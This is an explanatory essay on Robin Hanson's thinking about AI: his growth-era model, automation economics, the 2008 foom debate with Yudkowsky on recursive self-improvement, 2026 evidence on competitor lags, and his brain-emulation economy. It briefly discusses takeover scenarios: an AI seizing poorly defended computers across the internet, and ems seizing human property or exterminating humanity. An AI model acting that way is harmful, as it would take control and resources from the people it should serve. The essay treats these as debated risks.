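# Robin Hanson on AI: growth eras, sudden takeoff and an economy of brain emulations

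## Growth eras and the economics of automation

Robin Hanson is an American economist who has written about the economic effects of machine intelligence since the 1990s. He is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia and came to economics late. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. His work as a programmer included research on artificial intelligence. He writes the blog Overcoming Bias and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects, until the university closed it in April 2024.

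Much of Hanson's dispute with others about AI concerns how fast takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, will go and how many actors will share in it. Some expect a "foom", in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world within days to a few years. Hanson doubts that a single project will take most of the gains in this way, and argued the point at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. He does think the world economy as a whole may come to double in weeks, though readers sometimes mistake him for a sceptic about speed.

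Hanson measures growth throughout by doubling time, the time the economy takes to double in size. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows 4.7% a year doubles in about 15.

### Three eras and an extrapolation

Historians have long divided the human past into foraging, farming and industry. Hanson turned that division into a formal model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He took estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce, going back two million years. A few periods of steady exponential growth could reproduce them with an average error under 2%. He calls each period a growth mode; "growth era" is the plainer term.

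Hanson fitted the series in two ways. The first adds up four exponential curves. The second joins three curves with a formula from production theory, (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), in which a higher *a* makes the faster curve take over from the slower one more abruptly. For the transition to farming, *a* came out at 2.4, a sharp switch, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For the transition to industry it was 0.094, a very slow blend, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farm tools.

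| Era | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Doubling time, three joined curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Bridging curve with no clear meaning | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In round numbers, the economy doubled every 225,000 years in the hunting era, every 1,000 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore grew 225 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. If a fourth era sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every 24 to 82 days. Hanson prefers the three-curve fit, which has an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, and gets a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

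In 2008 he brought the idea to a wider audience with *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The essay forecasts a doubling time of "a week to a month", but its own figures, a 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, give three weeks to three months. Using the 6.3-year figure instead of 15 years gives roughly the forecast range.

Hanson estimates when the next transition will come by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. By his count it doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so by that standard a transition is already overdue. He treats the growth of animal brains as a still earlier era, in which brain size doubled sixteen times before humans appeared. If the industrial era lasts that many doublings, the next transition would come by about 2075.

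Hanson suggests that growth comes in eras because some ways of growing become possible only once the economy has reached a certain size, density or level of technology. A new sector then grows at its own fast rate inside the old economy, but isn't noticeable in the economic totals until it is large. He offers the number of scientific journals as a hint of this. It has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

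Whatever starts the next era must affect nearly everything. Hanson argues in the essay that even radical nanotechnology would only cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which is less than a tenth of American output. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would be a big enough change. He guesses that the first such machines will be ems, software copies of particular human brains.

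### How much the pattern can bear

Two past transitions are little evidence for predicting a third. Counting the step from brain growth to hunting makes three, but requires comparing the size of brains with the size of an economy. The prediction also depends on the choice of curve. With the sum of four curves, which fits the data almost equally well, Hanson's procedure gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. Doubling in four years would be remarkable by modern standards, but it is far slower than doubling in two weeks.

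The ancient data are also poor. The economic historian Brad De Long inferred early output from population, and population that far back is guesswork. Hanson relied on two estimates for everything before 10,000 BC, one of about ten thousand people two million years ago and one of about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. This weakness matters less because the speed-ups are so large. If the hunting figure is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast that uses it changes by a factor of two and is still measured in weeks.

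Hanson tested the method by cutting off the data at 1900 and predicting the next century. World product grew 37-fold. The four-curve sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the three-curve fit that he prefers predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry forty years too late. He concluded that dates are less reliable than growth rates. The abstract of the final version, *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. The opening of his magazine essay says that he expects a new discontinuity, but he noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft had said "may".

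A more basic objection is that there may have been no eras. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits the past twelve thousand years with a single accelerating curve. In his model, the growth rate rises as the economy's size to the power 0.55, with random shocks. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by some 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Because these shrinking times add up to a finite total, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, for which Roodman's median estimate is 2047. He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries would suggest, rather than as a literal forecast.

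Curves of this kind have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Hanson fitted a simple version to his own data with an average error of 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's treatment is much more careful, and most of his observations fall near the middle of the range his model gives. But he admits that it does not fit well with the nearly constant growth per person in the leading economies over two hundred years. Hanson's model assumes steady growth within an era.

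Hanson's preferred fit is hard to reconcile with recent growth. It has industry overtaking the older economy in 2020, when the formula implies growth halfway between the two rates, about 5.5% a year. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky points out that both models lead to drastic change this century. He also sees no strong reason why successive eras should follow any regular pattern in their timing or speed, and calls Hanson's extrapolation a best guess on the assumption that they do. That seems a fair assessment. History makes another large acceleration believable, but the figure of a few weeks also depends on the ratio between eras repeating, and a smooth curve like Roodman's has no such ratio.

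### From complement to substitute

The growth-era model contains no mechanism, so it cannot explain how machines would bring about the speed-up. Hanson supplied one in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he first drafted in 1998. The paper answers the old question of why machines have mostly raised wages for two centuries, when a machine that can do everything a worker does ought to lower them.

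His answer separates jobs from the workers who fill them. Jobs complement one another, so that doing one better makes the others worth more. Within any one job, a person and a machine are substitutes. The simplest version of the model is a standard production function:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Here Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. The new element is that L is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

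At first such machines cost far more than people, so nobody builds any. Ordinary computers get cheaper, output per person rises, and wages rise in proportion. Eventually computing becomes cheap enough for a machine worker to pay for itself. Investors then build machine workers whenever human labour would cost more, so wages cannot stay above the cost of a machine. Wages fall with computer prices, halving every two years in Hanson's example.

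Growth jumps at the same moment because factories can now produce the most important input on demand, at an ever lower price. With parameters Hanson calls conservative, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. People who live on wages may fall below subsistence, while those who own a steady share of the capital see their wealth grow as fast as the economy.

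The result is sensitive to how much work remains for humans. If customers keep paying for service because a human provides it, and human labour's weight in production falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero, the doubling time is 27 months and wages rise with output after all. If technology improves with experience, a drop in that weight from 0.25 to just 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Hanson used the version without this learning effect so that nobody could attribute his results to an exotic assumption.

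In another variant, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. The IEEE Spectrum essay compares this to a sea rising over a landscape of tasks. Wages can rise for a long time while the water moves slowly up the slopes, but if the land then flattens into a plateau, a small further rise floods most of it at once. Hanson expects such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines are ems, because an em's strengths and weaknesses would be close to a person's.

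Later theory supports the main result but leaves the result about wages unsettled. In their survey, the economists Philip Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but that wages could rise or fall.

### Automation so far

By the 2010s many commentators were saying that automation had begun to advance quickly. Keller Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for signs of this in O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. They collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of job were between 1999 and 2019, and examined which features of a job predicted how automated it was.

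Pay, employment and two published indices of "vulnerability" to automation explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were, while twenty-five ordinary job features explained about 55%. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which would also have been a reasonable predictor in 1950. A new kind of automation would be expected to change the predictors, but they stayed the same over the twenty years. Jobs that became more automated showed no systematic change in pay or employment.

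The average reported level of automation also stayed flat, but Hanson warns in *Automation*, his summary for Overcoming Bias, that the experts' standards may have drifted. If a level of automation that counted as high in 1999 seemed ordinary by 2019, a real increase could be missing from the ratings. In a May 2025 note added to a later post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he reported that five more years of data changed little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics likewise found little sign of faster job loss since 1999 in the occupations that writers on automation mention most often.

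The study is good evidence against the claims of the 2010s but weak evidence about what comes next, since even the extended data stop around 2024, and in Hanson's own model the years before machines can do most jobs look uneventful. For the same reason, the study does not support the reassurance in its abstract that workers have "little to fear" if a revolution does come. In Hanson's theory, such a revolution would make wages fall with the price of computers.

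### Weak links

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, makes the most developed case for a slower path. Jones thinks AI may well prove the most transformative technology of the modern era and could speed up growth. But he expects the gains to come slowly, because production is a chain of tasks and the weakest link limits the whole. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but people's productivity has risen far less.

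In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones calculates that an infinite supply of software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of its economy. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, highlights a larger case in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), in which output would rise by 19% if AI took over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

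The formal version is in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Like Hanson, they treat tasks as complements and let machines and people compete within each task. The models differ in one number, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how far plenty in one task can make up for scarcity in another. Hanson sets it at one, so unlimited output in some tasks can raise total output without limit. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so the scarcest task limits total output, however much the others produce.

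They calibrate the model to American data since 1950 and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. To measure which tasks firms had automated in which year, they asked ChatGPT, a step they acknowledge is shaky. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040. A critic at Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does.

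Weak links are a serious problem for predictions of explosive growth from AI that is brilliant at some tasks and useless at others. They are less of a problem for Hanson's scenario, because an em that can do nearly anything a person can would remove most human bottlenecks at once. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines take over the last human tasks. Land, energy and slow political institutions would remain bottlenecks, but Hanson's simple model leaves out such delays because it assumes that investors can build any amount of capital instantly.

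Growth has not sped up yet. American income per person has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, and Jones reports no break in the trend. In his machine-intelligence paper, Hanson cited a median projection from his early work on growth eras that the economy would be doubling every one to two years by around 2025. He said the projection was very uncertain, and it has turned out to be wrong. The growth-era model itself is harder to refute, because it predicts almost no warning before a transition. When Hanson simulated a transition that begins in 2041, the growth rate rose by less than 0.4% of its usual value in the year before and by 6% in the first year, a change small enough to be mistaken for an ordinary good year. By 2047 the simulated economy had grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

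## Would one AI project suddenly overtake the world?

Growth fast enough to double the economy in weeks could enrich everyone who owns a share of that economy, or nearly all the gains could go to whoever starts the growth. Hanson expects a distributed takeoff, in which the whole economy speeds up together. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued for a local takeoff, in which one project pulls ahead of everyone else.

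Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, where both then wrote. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI might suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

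Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence that can work on its own design gets better at improving itself as it goes, and that a few deep insights may be enough to build one. He concludes that a small team that finds those insights first could win everything.

### An intelligence that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky thinks of intelligence as the power to hit a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Randomly shuffled car parts would almost never form something that travels, so whatever reliably produces cars has a great deal of this power. Evolution and human thought both have it, but each has barely changed while its designs accumulated. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but genes seldom changed how selection itself works (sex and DNA are among the rare exceptions). Scientists build on earlier science with much the same brain that the first farmers had.

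An AI able to rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Each gain would help it find the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why such a system should keep to doubling times inferred from economic history. He thought its gains would probably either peter out or run away, because steady, moderate growth would need returns to shrink at exactly the right rate. He answered the objection that each improvement might take exponentially more work than the last by arguing that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards humans.

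Hanson tried to test this against the past. If changes to the designer matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson estimated that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry raised growth by broadly similar factors, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have raised it far more than the other two. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend past a change in its cause. Human engineers, all thinking at about the same speed, produced the steady improvement in computer chips known as Moore's law, and Yudkowsky argued that engineers who thought a million times faster ought to beat it. Hanson partly conceded the point, and put the chance that the historical series would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

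Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, since a trend that human minds produced is weak evidence about what happens once other minds do the work. But he claimed only "loose, qualitative conclusions", such as that things should speed up. Hanson already believes that they will, and whether the speed-up happens inside one machine is a separate question.

Hanson approached this question through a thought experiment about an imaginary company, UberTool. People use tools to make better tools, and now and then the tools in a set quickly improve one another. UberTool believes it has found such a set. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance, given that such bursts of improvement usually end quickly and that no more than three in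 history had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His ideas had a lasting influence, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

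Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak because a computer mouse doesn't improve its user's brain. That is a fair distinction, and it limits how much one team's failure can prove about machines that do the thinking themselves. But it doesn't rebut Hanson's argument that progress comes from thousands of small insights.

### Insight against accumulated content

Yudkowsky's best evidence for the power of a few insights was the human species. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans build rockets. He concluded that a modest change in design can increase ability enormously.

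Hanson thought that AI researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a system, and underrated content. A capable mind knows a vast number of particular things, which take a long time to gather. He was therefore sympathetic to Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's entries were only labels with no understanding behind them. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, and he considered even that nowhere near enough. He saw endless variations on a few architectural ideas in AI research, but no such run of discoveries.

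Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, where the comparison between humans and chimpanzees came up again. Hanson attributed the difference to culture. He argued that once people could copy one another's discoveries, small innovations accumulated across whole populations over many thousands of years. If he is right, humans' greater ability depended on shared content, so Yudkowsky's favourite example supports Hanson's view.

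That month Hanson also published "The Betterness Explosion", a parody in which someone discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to better himself and then the theory, and can soon rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because "better" covers many unrelated things that people want. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" likewise covers many separate mental skills. The parody makes explicit an assumption that the 2008 posts had left partly implicit, namely that intelligence is one thing, which one discovery could improve across the board.

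Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) put his side of the debate in economic terms. Its subject is the return a mind gets from using its thinking to improve that thinking. Brains use a lot of energy, yet our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so the extra tissue must have remained useful enough to justify the energy it used. This is decent evidence against sharply diminishing returns to brain size. It is weaker evidence about software, and it cannot separate the value of a bigger brain from the value of the culture that the brain could absorb.

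### Leaks, trade and lumps

Even a brilliant team has to keep its lead, and Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor beats the rest. Information leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy whatever works, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. Firms that need inputs from one another pass some of their gains to suppliers. They can also own shares in each other, so they lose less if a rival wins. The gap widens when designs are "lumpy", with quality depending on a few crucial choices. Bergal (2019), who interviewed Hanson for the research group AI Impacts, uses the term in the same way for AI as a whole, calling progress lumpy if it comes through a few big improvements and smooth if it comes steadily in small ones.

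Hanson thinks major transitions have become less winner-take-all over time. One form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, while farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage. He attributes the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some. The one he cared about most was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He also doubted that AI projects would share as freely as Engelbart had. Engelbart could give fellow scientists the mouse because they wanted much the same things, but projects building AIs with different values have less reason to share. An AI might also seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against latecomers. The dispute is thus about how fast a lead compounds and how fast knowledge spreads.

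Hanson and Yudkowsky got a test case for their disagreement in October 2017, when the London laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. The program learned Go purely by playing against itself and within days beat the version that had defeated a champion. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that it had needed none of the accumulated human knowledge of Go. He added that DeepMind had pulled ahead with a simple design rather than by buying components from other firms, and that the gains had come quickly even without self-improvement. He conceded that the lead might have come from Google's special chips or the laboratory's expertise.

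Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how such events are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He added that a simple tool for one game could not show how complex a broadly capable system must be. Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. In 2018 Hanson offered a test based on citations, which follow nearly the same unequal pattern in every field of research. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, with more of it coming from a few big advances, the field's citations should be unusually concentrated. He expected that they were not. He soon noted a weakness in the test. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its advance, in which case lumpy and smooth fields would look alike.

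*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) added a distinction between lumps of innovation and lumps of task. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that advanced AI would come as many narrow services, often from separate firms, with separate services for learning a skill and for using it. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that a unified agent would outperform a collection of services, because machine-learning systems trained as a whole tend to beat systems with hand-designed structure.

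This reminded Hanson of an old worry about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopoly in each industry, but firms usually gain from making something themselves only when the work needs tight coordination or a contract is hard to write. He added that anyone who fears giant AI firms could start by removing rules that favour size, such as taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them. The analogy is useful but may fail in an important way. Large firms struggle partly because people are hard to coordinate, and many copies of one AI might coordinate more easily.

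### How close the competitors have stayed

The record since then supports Hanson on leaks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared the best models companies offer to the public with "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

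These figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot easily train for. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even so, ten months is far short of the lead that Yudkowsky had in mind, and the leaders are not small teams. Progress has required vast spending on chips and data centres. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion on its stock-market debut in November 2026.

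Reasoning models are a harder test because they are a plausible example of a large lump. Developers train them to work through a problem step by step, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

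In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger splits that index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. The blogger suggests that the same innovation reached Anthropic later. If so, a lump of innovation big enough to double a company's pace gave it a lead of about a year. The Chinese firm DeepSeek followed even more quickly. Its open-weight reasoning model R1 came out only 130 days behind the proprietary models by Raschka's measure.

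Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about architecture and content. *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (Buchanan, 2026) discusses a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew on decades of AI history to argue that general methods using more computing power beat systems into which researchers build their own knowledge. Cyc relied on such built-in knowledge, while large language models use a general method, with a fairly simple design repeated at enormous scale.

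Language models owe much of their ability to the immense body of human writing they absorb in training. Hanson was right that a capable mind needs a great deal of content, but wrong about how machines would get it. This matters for his larger argument because a single company can download in bulk what he expected a whole community to assemble piece by piece.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The loop in Yudkowsky's first step now partly exists. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. He also describes a study that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". nostalgebraist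 doubts this attribution because OpenAI made a similar jump in 2024, before coding agents were very useful.

A more dramatic sign comes from OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 the company published results for 13 models, tested on its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

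Ordinary human research, rather than runaway self-improvement, could explain a sudden jump in AI capability. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of such research into a model that appeared around March 2026, and had computing power to spare for the next ones. If so, many small innovations reached the world at once. Hanson could say that innovation had been smooth all along, but a competitor would still have faced a sudden jump.

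The measure is also narrow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. A METR research note of December 5, 2026 adds that two broader indices of capability show no matching break, perhaps because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

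Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on the returns that Yudkowsky asked about in 2013. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI able to automate AI research could set off runaway progress through better software if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance. Shortages of computing power for experiments, or the time it takes to train each new system, could still hold progress back. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiplies the strengths of the links around each loop from better AI to better research and back. By Wu's rough calculation, the loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

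If a stronger loop made everyone's progress seven times as fast, a three-month lag would represent as much progress as a 21-month lag did before. Companies could stay three months apart while the gap in ability between them grew very wide. The short lags of 2026 are therefore good evidence about AI so far, but much weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research.

Faster progress would also make secrecy more valuable. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies. OpenAI did publish its loss figures, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The leaks Hanson relies on depend partly on company policies, which could change.

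### What neither man predicted

In 2008 both men thought the feasible routes to machine intelligence were hand-written code and brain emulation. Neither predicted that companies would train huge neural networks on human writing and only partly understand the result. Yudkowsky had attacked the hope of building a mind without understanding how it works. Neither described years in which AIs outperform experts at many tasks and help build their successors while several companies take turns in the lead.

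Yudkowsky has since said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than he had argued, because general ability needed so little architectural complexity. He now thinks that capability can rise fast well before any foom begins, and that AI might stay short of superintelligence for a while. These changes make his position easier to defend, but they give up much of his 2008 picture, in which self-improvement drove the fast gains.

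Hanson has kept to his view in debates since 2023. By the standard he set after AlphaGo Zero, two big lumps of progress in a row would count against that view, and large language models followed by reasoning models look a good deal like two lumps. His best reply is that competitors soon had both kinds of model.

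## The em economy

Since at least 1994, Hanson has argued that the first machines able to do nearly everything a person can may well be brain emulations, or ems, each detailed enough to behave as the original person would. Ems are different from the language models that now lead the field.

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can work out what the program does and rewrite it, or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. The emulator runs the program unchanged, so she doesn't need to know how the program works. Likewise, engineers could run a brain in software if they knew how each type of cell handles signals, even if nobody understood how the cells together produce a mind.

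Making an em requires cheap, fast computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and working models of every type of brain cell. Hanson told Horgan that none of these was good enough yet but that all of them probably would be within about a century. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a broad transition that people can see coming if computers are the last of the three to be ready, but a narrow one that takes the world by surprise if cell models are last. One of his policy recommendations is to speed up work on cell models.

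Hanson had set out the core of the scenario 22 years earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay for the futurist magazine Extropy that called ems "uploads". His AI research had given him the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers as powerful as a brain might exist well before anyone could program them to think, and copying the software in people's heads would avoid that problem.

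The book keeps the essay's economics and adds the physics, cities, politics and love lives of the society that would follow. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard results from many sciences to work out what that society would be like.

### From copying to subsistence wages

The essay's central example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. A copy of her needs no childhood or law school, so it can start work at once. If lawyers earn more than an em costs to run, the copy can borrow the money for its hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still find life worth living. Most ems might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but if a few accept and nobody stops them, those few will keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest level they will tolerate.

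As an invented example, suppose 1,000 human lawyers earn $80 an hour, an em lawyer costs $5 an hour to run, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. The first copy earns about $75 an hour more than it costs, so lenders readily fund others. With 16,000 lawyers the wage is $20. With 256,000 it is $5, and further copies would be unprofitable. Lawyers as a group now earn sixteen times as much as before, but each earns too little to support a human and just enough to run an em.

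In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He expects this by the time ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. Skilled ems would earn little more than others. In a passage that Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, quotes on the website Econlib, Hanson points out that the best lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

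A factor of four allows very different lives. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, asks in his *Book review* whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. A commenter beneath the review, evidently Hanson, guesses that 10% is typical. Such ems would be poor in an unusual sense, because they need never be hungry, ill or cold, and a virtual mansion costs little more than a virtual hut. McCluskey suggests that one could equally call them rich people with high living expenses.

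### Clans, spurs and fast cities

Because employers could copy any worker, Hanson expects them to copy the best, with most wages going to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. Clan members would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions, and would typically work twelve hours a day of their own time. Members of a clan would trust one another more than family members do now, so clans would also handle finance, legal liability and politics.

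"Spurs" would do most of the work. An em makes these copies at the start of a working day, and they end or retire when the day is over. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what they learn is lost. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once and is then copied in that rested state for each day's operations. Although this sounds like repeated death to most people, Hanson expects successful ems to see it as closer to forgetting a party, because ems who can't bear the idea will have fewer copies.

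The cost of an em's hardware is roughly proportional to its speed. The typical em in the book runs a thousand times as fast as a human. At that speed, two ems must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk in virtual reality without a noticeable delay, and an hour's flight would feel like six weeks. Ems therefore crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Ems retire by slowing down. An em running at a thousandth of human speed costs so little that modest savings could support it indefinitely, if the civilisation around it lasts.

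In the book, the economy doubles every month. Hanson bases this rate partly on his growth eras and partly on the time a factory needs to make its own weight in similar machines, which he estimates at one to three months. As in his machine-intelligence model, growth comes mainly from factories making workers on demand, and the speed of ems adds little. At this rate, the era might last only one or two calendar years before something else replaced it.

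Humans could no longer earn wages in this economy, but they would start out owning it. Their share of total wealth would shrink while that wealth grew very fast, so Hanson compares them to retirees and advises people to own assets that don't depend on wages. In the 1994 essay he recommended taxing ems and compensating those who lose out, rather than a ban. A delay would let computers get cheaper, which would make the eventual change more sudden and give the earliest ems a bigger advantage.

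The retirement might not last. Caplan points out that many generations of ems would pass in one human year. He calculates that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be about 40%. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. When the two debated the book publicly in October 2016, Caplan reported that Hanson gave a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year. Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30%. Even that is a very large risk for a future he presents as mostly attractive.

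### How human would ems remain?

Alexander accepts most of the analysis but doubts that ems would remain people for long. Drugs can already suppress sexual desire or sharpen concentration. In an em, the same effects could be confined to one part of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects and a backup in case of mistakes. Researchers could run trials on thousands of identical copies. Alexander expects employers to use such tools until ems want nothing except to do their current task, and perhaps to take control of the brain's reward centres as well. The economy would then grow, but nobody in it would enjoy the proceeds.

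In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that this misjudges what makes people productive. Even well-motivated workers do better with breaks. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and people who only do their tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate friends and allies. He adds that Alexander, who held a demanding job while writing long essays, is the kind of person that people in an em economy would want to copy as he is.

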